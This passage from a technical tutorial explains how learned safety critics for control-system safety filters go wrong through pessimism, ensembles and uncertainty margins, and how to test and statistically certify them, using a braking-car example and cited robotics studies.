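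The penalty needs care in a reachability critic because it also raises some scores. Suppose 90 per cent of the buffer's actions are full braking and 10 per cent are coasting, while the task policy coasts half the time. With α = 0.1 m, the score for coasting falls by 0.4 m and the score for full braking rises by 0.04 m. Each undiscounted target includes the next state's raised score, so the increases add up to about 1.1 m over the 25 steps that the car takes to stop from 5 m/s, and the penalty produces false safes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid this because their target follows the policy's own actions, whose scores fall on average. If the target instead takes a maximum over actions, the penalty has to apply to the actions that the critic scores highest.

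The penalty also applies only at states with a recorded action. When a recording of a coasting car ends at 5 m and 5 m/s, that last state has no recorded action, so the loss contains no term for it. If the critic outputs +0.5 there, the penalty does not correct it.

Later methods handle missing actions differently. Jiang and colleagues fit a state's value only to the scores of recorded actions, using an asymmetric loss that pulls the value towards the best score, so untried actions never enter a target. But if the recorded drivers never braked harder than 1 m/s², the critic learns their stopping distance of v²/2. At 4 m/s, it then puts the boundary at 8 m instead of 4 m. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains normally on the recorded data and applies pessimistic estimates only to samples from a generative model.

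### Taking the lowest of several critics

Another approach is to train several critics and believe the most cautious one:

V(s) = maxₐ minᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

In the earlier example of a doomed car with five braking rates and unbiased errors, a single critic classified the state as safe 88 per cent of the time. With four critics whose errors are independent, the rate falls to 18 per cent, because all four must overrate the same action. However, using four critics also raises the rate of false unsafe verdicts for the safe car at 4.25 m from 3 to 72 per cent.

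Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to check a policy's actions against a budget for future costs. They take the highest of four cost predictions, which is equivalent to taking the lowest of four safety scores, and call this a heuristic. The filter's average cost was equal to or lower than the baseline's in all five simulated benchmarks, and its reward was higher in four. The comparison tested the whole filter, so it doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect.

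### Counting uncertainty as failure

A designer can also change the failure margin itself. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train a safety critic inside a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras and sensors will register next. Several additional networks predict the same next step, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u for each transition. The new margin is

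min{ ℓ(s), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the tolerated uncertainty and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the system has failed or if the model no longer knows what will happen. The ordinary safety equation then carries this back to earlier states, so the critic also gives a negative score to states from which the robot cannot avoid entering unfamiliar territory.

This would fix the critic that output 0.5 everywhere because no recorded car came within half a metre of the wall. If the world model simulates cars into that last half-metre and the predictors disagree there, every car that cannot stop before reaching it gets a negative score, including every car that cannot avoid hitting the wall. The boundary moves from v²/4 to v²/4 + 0.5.

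Seo and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41 per cent of attempts without a filter, 30 per cent with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20 per cent with the uncertainty-aware filter. But the uncertainty-aware filter intervened in 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the other filter, and left 8 per cent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 per cent. Two reachability critics trained with conservative losses had failure rates of 33 and 41 per cent, although they probably differed from the other filters in more than the loss.

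Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar condition while the system is still learning. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and defines a set of sufficiently certain state-action pairs,

{ (s, a) : H(s′) ≤ λ }

where H(s′) is the entropy of the predicted next state, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. The filter trains entirely inside the model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that stays safe and certain, and −1/(1 − γ) on leaving, which ends the simulation. A run that lasts T steps before leaving therefore scores

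(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This critic measures time instead of distance, so a score of zero does not mark the boundary of the safe set. At γ = 0.99, it means that the system stays safe and certain for about 69 steps.

The filtered policy then collects real data, the models retrain on it, and the certain set grows. On a cart that had to reach a goal while balancing a pole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure during training. On both this task and a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods. These counts exclude any failures in the initial data set. Eisele and colleagues did not test the filter without the uncertainty condition. A method with a similar dynamics model but no filter earned higher rewards on both tasks.

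### Scoring another policy's actions

The opposite of presuming that unfamiliar actions are unsafe is to record them. Nakamura and colleagues needed to do so because their filter compares many actions instead of switching to a safety policy. It looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(s, a) − ε ≥ α ( Q(s, a_safe) − ε )

where a_safe is the safety policy's action, ε is a small allowance for error, and α is between 0 and 1. For the car at 4 m/s with a metre to spare, α = 0.85 and ε = 0 allow a loss of at most 0.15 m per tenth of a second, so the car must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. To find that limit, the critic has to score moderate braking correctly. A critic trained only on its safety policy's actions has seen nothing but full braking.

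Their repair is the half-and-half replay buffer described earlier, without which the robot arm lifting the bag of sweets spilled more often.

In a second test, a learned policy controlled the arm in 60 trials per method. It lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent of trials without a filter and in 80 per cent with the new filter. A filter that switched to the safety policy also prevented every spill, but it stalled so often that the success rate stayed at 38 per cent. Without the smoother failure margin that Nakamura and colleagues also introduced, the new filter's success rate was only 38 per cent, so the improvement to 80 per cent does not show the value of mixing the data.

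The repair itself adds caution because the same policy supplies both the action in each stored transition and the next action used in the target. If a driver coasts all the way to the wall, even the first coasting step scores far too low, as it did with long targets from old recordings. Taking the maximum over next actions avoids this.

### What pessimism gives up

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that conservative critics raise predicted costs over large regions, which blurs the boundary between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions. A policy that learns from such a critic gets little indication of which direction is safer. On a simulated driving task, they found that the mean squared error between the slopes of the critic's cost map and the true slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

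One proposed method weights the penalty on each sample by how uncertain the critic is about it, with extra weight where the predicted cost is above average. It also pulls the most uncertain predictions towards the costs of similar recorded samples. Together these changes reduced the slope error to 0.10. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe regions, 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic, and a safety filter depends more on that contrast than on accurate slopes. In a task where a car had to press the right button, the new critic earned more reward after training but incurred about twice the cost, 15.9 against 7.9, with large variation between runs. Pulling predictions towards the costs of similar samples is also risky near a boundary, where the nearest recorded states may all be safe.

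How much of the safe set pessimism gives up depends on where it applies. Take the earlier critic for the braking car that is exact up to 3 m/s, the highest speed in its data, and extrapolates in a straight line above that:

| Correction | Safe states given up | Doomed states still scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.5% |
| Margin of 0.5 m everywhere | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Margin of 2.25 m everywhere | 27% | 0% |
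| All speeds above 3 m/s count as unsafe | 34% | 0% |

About three quarters of the safe states that the half-metre margin gives up are at speeds where the critic was already exact. The unsafe states still labelled safe are all above 4.4 m/s, where collisions are worst. Li and colleagues' threshold result requires a uniform margin to exceed the largest error, which here takes 2.25 m. Choosing that figure requires already knowing the exact answer. At 2 m/s, a filter with this margin would begin stopping the car at 3.25 m instead of 1 m.

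Treating unvisited speeds as unsafe excludes more of the rectangle, but no safe states at 3 m/s or below, so a driver who stays in that range can still use every safe state in it. The car cannot accelerate, so a car in that range cannot be forced into the unvisited speeds. On a system where that could happen, some visited states would also be treated as unsafe.

The loss also shrinks as the designer collects more data. The share of safe states given up falls from 34 to 17 per cent if the recordings reach 4 m/s, and to 6 per cent if they reach 5 m/s. A half-metre margin, by contrast, stays the same unless someone lowers it.

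But a filter that forbids unfamiliar states also prevents the system from collecting data on them. Dyna-SAuR allows some uncertainty, so each round of data can extend slightly beyond the last. This worked well for the cart, whose goal was far outside the initial data. For the walking robot, which has 17 state variables, the certain set grew less and performance levelled off. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that expanding the set efficiently in high dimensions remains a limitation. If a simulator can start from any state, the designer can add the missing states to the data directly.

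### When uncertainty estimates fail

An ensemble detects missing data only if its members disagree where the data is missing. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train their critics on the same batches and vary only the random seed, so the critics can extrapolate in similar ways. Suppose several critics for the car are exact up to 3 m/s and extrapolate beyond that in straight lines whose slopes differ by up to 0.05 either way. At 8 m and 6 m/s, they output between 1.10 and 1.40 m, but the true value is −1 m. Their disagreement is small, and even the lowest output is more than two metres too high. Training each critic on a different part of the data would not help much, because no part contains a fast car. A measure of distance from the recorded states would flag this car.

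The measure of familiarity has to cover the action as well as the state. Seo and colleagues found that a world model can make a familiar-looking prediction from an unfamiliar input. In one example, a simulated car drove into an obstacle that the data did not cover, and the model predicted that the car would reappear in a safe place. When they measured only how familiar the predicted state looked, the critic identified 56 per cent of unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87 per cent, and their own measure reached 95 per cent.

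Random variation can also look like missing data. When Seo and colleagues used a measure that did not separate the two, the robot arm's failure rate was slightly lower, at 18 per cent, but the arm left 28 per cent of attempts unfinished. More data would not remove this caution, because the variation remains however often the robot repeats the action.

The threshold matters as much as the measure. Seo and colleagues set theirs from held-out recordings, using a statistical method that limits how often familiar transitions are flagged as unfamiliar but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones are caught. When they raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3 on the simulated car, the share of unsafe states that the critic classified correctly fell from 95 to 43 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 had a smaller effect, reducing the share of safe states classified correctly from 93 to 85 per cent.

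Finally, a familiar state can still have the wrong score. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their model can make inaccurate predictions even where it has data, and they assume that no unknown disturbances occur in use. If the car's brakes wear down, it needs more room to stop, but its position and speed look as familiar as before and the predictors still agree.

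## Testing a trained critic for coverage gaps

Some coverage gaps remain whatever the training method, so we have to look for them before a filter relies on the critic. The tests below are in order of increasing effort. Counts, distances, residuals and disagreement between critics can only suggest where a critic may be wrong. To confirm an error, we have to compare the critic's output with the correct answer from a grid solution or a simulation.

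The earlier critic that was trained only on speeds up to 3 m/s, and extrapolates linearly above that, is a good test case. It misclassifies 3.75 per cent of the car's state rectangle, and all of these errors are unsafe states labelled safe.

### Counting the buffer by score and by region

The first step is to count the buffer's states by the critic's score. If the slow recordings cover their half of the rectangle evenly, 1.9 per cent of their states score within 0.1 m of zero, the same share as in a uniform sample of the whole rectangle. The overall share therefore looks healthy even though none of these states is faster than 3 m/s, a gap that shows up when the count is split by speed.

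The regions should be defined by the variables that most affect safety, such as speed or which of a walking robot's feet touch the ground. It also helps to count the recorded actions in each region and the recordings that continue from it to a failure or a safe stop.

Counting only low-scoring states would miss the worst errors. For example, a car at 8.9 m moving at 6 m/s is doomed, but the critic scores it 2.15, which places it outside the predicted band and among the states that appear comfortably safe. An empty region is therefore worth checking whatever the critic's scores there.

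### Distance to the data

Regions are coarse, so we next measure how far each test state is from the nearest recorded one. We first divide each variable by its range, so that metres and metres per second are comparable. For a car at 6 m and 5 m/s, the nearest recorded speed is 3 m/s, a third of the speed range away. We judge whether that is far by comparing it with the distances measured the same way for states in episodes held back from training. For a critic Q(s, a), the distance should include the action.

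This distance check works well for the car but poorly in high dimensions. With a million uniform samples of two variables, the nearest sample is typically about 0.0005 of a variable's range away. With ten variables, it is typically more than 0.2 away, so even well-covered states look isolated. A short distance also doesn't guarantee that the critic's sign is correct, since two states a few centimetres apart can lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

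### Where several critics disagree on the sign

If we train several critics from different random seeds, we can mark the states where their scores differ in sign. At 6 m/s, the earlier critics with slightly different slopes differ in sign over only 30 cm, and all of them wrongly score the car as safe over the next two metres. This test can therefore find states worth investigating, but agreement among the critics is weak evidence that a state's score is correct.

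Training several critics also shows how much their safety depends on the seed. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five reachability critics for a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, changing only the seed. With each critic in turn as the filter, the car collided or left the road in 2 to 22 per cent of 50 trials, against 46 per cent without a filter. A filter that combined all five had a rate of 4 per cent, which was much lower than the worst critic's rate but not lower than the best's. The 2 per cent rate reflects one failure in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 per cent. Tests should therefore use the exact network that will be deployed, and many more than 50 trials.

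### Residuals on new transitions

Residuals on the training data are a weak test for coverage gaps, because training has already reduced them. New transitions from the regions that look empty are more useful. For example, if a car at 6 m and 5 m/s brakes fully for a tenth of a second, it reaches 5.51 m and 4.8 m/s, and the critic's score falls from 0.75 m to 0.56 m. The score should not fall under full braking, so the 0.19 m residual indicates a problem with the critic.

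It also understates the problem, because the score at 6 m is a full metre too high. The residuals add up to the whole metre only when summed over the ten steps the car takes to slow to 3 m/s. A constant error leaves no residual at these speeds, so summing the residuals would not reveal it.

For ordinary sums of rewards, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a critic's average Bellman residual only loosely constrains its average value error. With γ at 0.99, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

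Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, saw the same weakness in safety critics for a cart balancing a pole. They measured the share of states at which a critic met two conditions. A failed state must have a negative score, and a state with a non-negative score must have some action that leads to a score at least 90 per cent as high. Two network designs had similar residuals, 2.4 and 2.1, and their policies balanced the pole for about the same time, but the first met the conditions at 48 per cent of states and the second at 75 per cent. A third design had the lowest residual of the three, 0.96, but met them at only 60 per cent.

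Checking these conditions requires a simulator but no true safety values. In the car example, the check flags the state at 6 m and 5 m/s, where the best next score is only 75 per cent of the current one. But a critic that scores every state 0.5 m too high passes the check throughout the rectangle. The error is detectable only in states past the wall. For a car stopped 20 cm past it, for example, the critic outputs +0.3 m instead of −0.2 m.

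The largest residual is more informative than the average. In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proved that for networks trained on the differential equation for the safety value over a finite horizon, the largest error in the value shrinks to zero if the largest residual does. The proof assumes the exact solution is smooth, but many safety values have kinks. In practice, one also has to estimate the largest residual from samples, which must include the region where the residual is large.

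### A grid solution for a smaller problem

If the system has no more than about five state variables, a grid solver can compute the boundary directly. For a larger system, the designer can simplify the task until a grid is feasible, for example by keeping only one obstacle, and run the same training code on the simplified task. If the critic misplaces the boundary even there, high dimension is not the only problem.

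Such a comparison shows where the errors are and how large they are. Hofgard compared a trained network with the known solution for two aircraft on a possible collision course, a problem with three state variables. After about 16 hours of training on the average residual, the network's boundary was visibly wrong when the aircraft faced each other. About five more minutes of training on the largest residual brought it closer to the true boundary.

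Grid solutions have errors too. Feng and colleagues tested one on a game with four state variables, in which a vehicle avoids a person who tries to collide with it. In 20,000 simulated runs, the grid solver had 1,569 false positives, which are starting states that it classified as safe but from which its own policy failed. The learned critic had 206. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical artefacts where the value changes sharply. Where a grid and a critic disagree, a simulation should determine which is right.

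Testing a critic on a simplified problem cannot reveal gaps that involve the variables the problem leaves out. For example, a critic may handle one obstacle correctly and still fail between two obstacles.

### Labelling states by simulation

For a large system, the final test is to run simulations under the best available safety policy until the system fails or comes to a safe stop. The starting states should include the critic's predicted band, the regions where the buffer is empty, and a random sample of all the states the critic classifies as safe, which can reveal doomed states with high scores. For the critic trained on slow driving, 5 per cent of the states it classifies as safe are doomed, so a few hundred runs from the random sample would reveal the error.

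The halving search that Lee and colleagues applied to the critic's scores also works with simulated outcomes. At 5 m/s, a run from 4 m ends in a collision and a run from 10 m does not, and six halvings of that interval locate the boundary to within 10 cm. The search doesn't use the critic's own estimate of the boundary, which is 5.25 m. In a system with many variables, however, each search finds only one point on the boundary.

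As with simulated training labels, a run may fail only because the policy is poor. If the policy brakes at just 1.5 m/s², this search makes an exact critic look two metres too optimistic. It is worth searching for a better sequence of actions from the same state before counting a failure against the critic.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

A critic that scores every state 5 cm too high classifies 99.5 per cent of the car's rectangle correctly but misclassifies half of the doomed states in the boundary band. Its overall accuracy is high because most states are far from the boundary, where a 5 cm error doesn't change the classification.

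A perfect test result can mislead in the same way. Suppose a critic gives the correct verdict on all of 10,000 uniformly drawn states. If its true error rate were ε, it would pass N independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this probability to β gives the largest error rate that we cannot rule out with confidence 1 − β, and the number of tests needed for a chosen bound:

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

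At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/N. For 10,000 tested states, this is 0.03 per cent. But only about 190 of them lie in the band, and the bound there is 1.6 per cent, more than 50 times as high.

| Error rate to rule out in the band | Band tests without an error, 95% confidence | Same, 99.9% confidence | Uniform draws that yield the 95% number |
|---|---|---|---|
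| 5% | 59 | 135 | about 3,100 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | about 15,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | about 155,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | about 1.6 million |

Drawing test states directly from the band therefore saves about 98 per cent of the work if the band is in the right place. If the band is based on the critic's own scores, errors in those scores carry over into the test.

The tests must also be independent. The 25 states recorded during one emergency stop count as one test, because they share the same safety value. A bound for the whole band can also hide a part of it where the error rate is higher. If we divide the band into six speed ranges and run 500 tests in each without an error, the bound for each range alone is 0.6 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all six bounds at once, we have to divide β by six, which raises each bound to just under 1 per cent.

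### Certifying a claimed safe set

The same reasoning can certify the set of states that a critic calls safe, even if some tests fail. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, start with a set S, usually all states whose learned value exceeds some threshold δ. They draw N independent states from S, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then find an ε for which

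Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With probability at least 1 − β, the share of S that is doomed or has failed is then at most ε. For k = 0, the condition reduces to the earlier (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. A poor policy can make the result too pessimistic but not too optimistic, since every doomed state fails under any policy. The runs must be long enough to reach the failure, though, or the guarantee covers only the simulated period.

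Lin and Bansal derive this result in two ways. Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement on all possible cases with the same requirement on a random sample, and bounds how often a new case will violate it. Conformal prediction uses ranks instead. If a new state comes from the same distribution as the N tested ones, its run is equally likely to take any place when we order all N + 1 runs by their lowest failure margin. The chance that it is not among the k + 1 worst, and so stays safe, is

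(N − k) / (N + 1)

With no failures in 190 band tests, the expected safe share is 99.5 per cent. This is an average over all the test samples we might have drawn, and ours may have had unusually few failures. For a single sample, the safe share follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its 95 per cent lower limit is 98.4 per cent, which matches the 1.6 per cent limit on the failure rate above. Lin and Bansal prove that the two approaches give the same bound.

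*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* describes an earlier method by the same researchers that allowed no failures. It raised δ to the highest score of any state that failed, drew a new sample above that threshold, and repeated this until every state in a sample stayed safe. For a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, with a deliberately undertrained network, the method needed four rounds of 75,683 runs and ended with δ at 0.37 m. This search finds failing states with high scores, but a single one can raise the threshold for the whole state space.

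Allowing failures avoids this. Lin and Bansal ran 3,684,118 simulations of three cars avoiding each other, a system with nine state variables, with β at 10⁻¹⁶. With that many simulations, a set with no failures can be certified as 99.999 per cent safe, and one with 731 failures as 99.974 per cent safe. Accepting the slightly weaker guarantee increased the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

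### What a certificate leaves open

The guarantee is about the share of states under the sampling distribution, so it says nothing about any particular state. The critic trained on slow driving shows what can go wrong:

| Threshold δ | Share of the rectangle called safe | Share of those states that are doomed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 74% | 5.1% |
| 1 m | 64% | 1.5% |
| 2 m | 54% | 0.07% |
| 2.25 m | 51% | 0% |

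With δ set to 2 m, 100,000 runs would produce about 66 failures, enough to certify that at least 99.9 per cent of the set is safe. But the states where a collision is unavoidable all lie above 5.8 m/s. Suppose a driver enters 10 m from the wall at 6 m/s and coasts, and the filter checks the next state every tenth of a second. The filter lets the car get to 8.8 m from the wall, where the critic's score is 2.05 and the true value is −0.2. The car then brakes fully and hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. The certificate is still correct even though every run of this driver ends in a collision.

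Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that their certificates have this limit. The certificates bound failures for states drawn from the sampling distributions, not for the states that the running system visits. Conformal guarantees for reachable sets have the same weakness that Liu and colleagues described for random sampling, because the certified set can still have the wrong shape.

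One remedy is to test the system from starting states drawn from the distribution expected in use. After tuning their filter, Tabbara and colleagues run the complete system, with its task controller and filter, from such states and count the runs that fail. This gives a bound on the failure rate a user will see, but only for that distribution of starting states and that controller.

The tuning shows why this last step is needed. Tabbara and colleagues simulate the safety policy from 10,000 states, measure how much the critic overestimates each outcome, and raise the filter's threshold by a high quantile of these errors. For the critic trained on slow driving, the 94th percentile error is 1.74 m when the calibration states cover the car's whole rectangle. It is only 0.14 m when they come from drivers who stay below 4 m/s, and a correction that small is useless at 6 m/s. In the overtaking task,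 raising the threshold did not reliably reduce violations, and the critic with the largest correction had the most. They suspect small samples and a shift in the data, since a higher threshold makes the filter override earlier, in states that were rare in the safety policy's training.

A certificate also needs a fresh sample if earlier samples influenced the threshold. Smith and colleagues draw a ball around a point on the edge of a certified region, shrink it whenever a simulated run from inside fails, and stop when a whole batch succeeds. They treat only the last batch as verification and leave a guarantee for the full procedure to future work. If each threshold has at most a chance β of passing by luck, and we try ten and keep whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be up to ten times β. Dividing β by ten corrects this but requires about 1.8 times as many tests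 per threshold at 95 per cent confidence.

Conformal prediction can also guide the search for errors. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses it to estimate where the next sample will be most useful, without assuming a particular form for the value function.

### What verification revealed about published critics

Feng and colleagues applied Lin and Bansal's method to several critics. Their verified volume is the share of the state space that lies above some threshold and that they could certify to fail at most 1 per cent of the time, with β at 10⁻¹⁰. These are the averages over five training runs on the quadrotor task:

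| Method | States called safe | Verified | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 67.67% | 0% | 0.00% |
| Earlier method of Feng, Qiu and Bansal | 2.06% | 0% | 0.63% |
| New method | 3.73% | 3.65% | 4.82% |

The baseline's critic classified two thirds of the state space as safe, but its policy did not keep the quadrotor safe from any tested state. The critic was almost certainly far too optimistic, because failure is unavoidable from most states in this task. The zero in the verified column alone would not show this, since a useless policy would produce the same result even with a perfect critic.

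The blocked-road task shows how an error rate can mislead. Feng and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of failed runs whose starting state the critic had called safe. From realistic starts, which are all safe by construction, the new method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. Its critic had correctly called every start safe, so all 286 failures counted as false positives and the rate was

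286 / (286 + 0) = 100 per cent

The earlier method called all of these starts unsafe, so its false-positive rate was zero even though its policy succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of runs. Ranking the methods by verified volume gave a sensible result, with 100 per cent of the realistic starts verified for the new method and none for the earlier one. Over the entire state space, the new method verified 3.76 per cent, while the baseline called 13.19 per cent safe but verified none.

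These results do not isolate the effect of boundary sampling, because the new method also differs in its networks, training targets and policy learning. Tests on a system with 40 state variables and a known exact solution suggest that these other differences matter. The false-positive rate was 23 per cent for the reinforcement-learning baseline, 2.3 per cent for the new method and 2.6 per cent for the earlier method, which labels uniformly sampled states.

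### From symptom to cause

We cannot tell what caused a false safe from the error alone. Raising γ and retraining on the same data shrinks discount bias but leaves errors from missing data.

To test whether the network is large enough, we can fit the same network directly to simulated outcomes and check it on states held back from the fit. If it now gets the boundary right, it was large enough, and the training targets or the data were at fault. Lin and Bansal used such a refit as a repair, weighting cautious errors a thousandth as heavily as optimistic ones. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, they could certify no states at 99.99 per cent before the refit and 19 per cent of the state space after it.

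The policy needs a separate check, because it can perform well even when the critic is poor. When Feng and colleagues used a time step of 0.3 s on the blocked road, the critic classified every realistic starting state as unsafe, yet the policy succeeded from 79 per cent of them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| False safes cluster in a region with few or no recorded states | Coverage | Start simulations there, let some continue to failure, retrain, and test on new states |
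| Residuals are small, but simulated runs from states with high scores fail | Coverage: the recordings stop before the failure | Extend the recordings to the failure and build targets from many steps |
| False safes form a strip along a well-covered boundary, and the strip narrows as γ rises | Discount | Raise γ further or use multi-step targets |
| False safes remain at a high γ, but a direct fit to simulated outcomes removes them | Slow spread of information between bootstrapped estimates | Train for longer or use multi-step targets |
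| The network misjudges held-back states even after a direct fit to many simulated outcomes | Network capacity | Enlarge the network or divide the horizon among several |
| Runs from states called safe fail, but a search finds actions that avoid the failure | Weak fallback policy | Train the policy from those states, then repeat the simulations |
| Violations increase when the filter's threshold rises | Weak fallback policy in states where it now takes over earlier | Train it on data collected with several thresholds |
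| The critic rejects states from which simulated runs stay safe | Coverage of the safe actions, or too much pessimism | Record the best safe action there, then reduce the penalty if the error remains |
| The claimed safe set passes verification, but the system fails in use | The test states differ from those in use | Test the complete system from realistic starts with its actual task controller |
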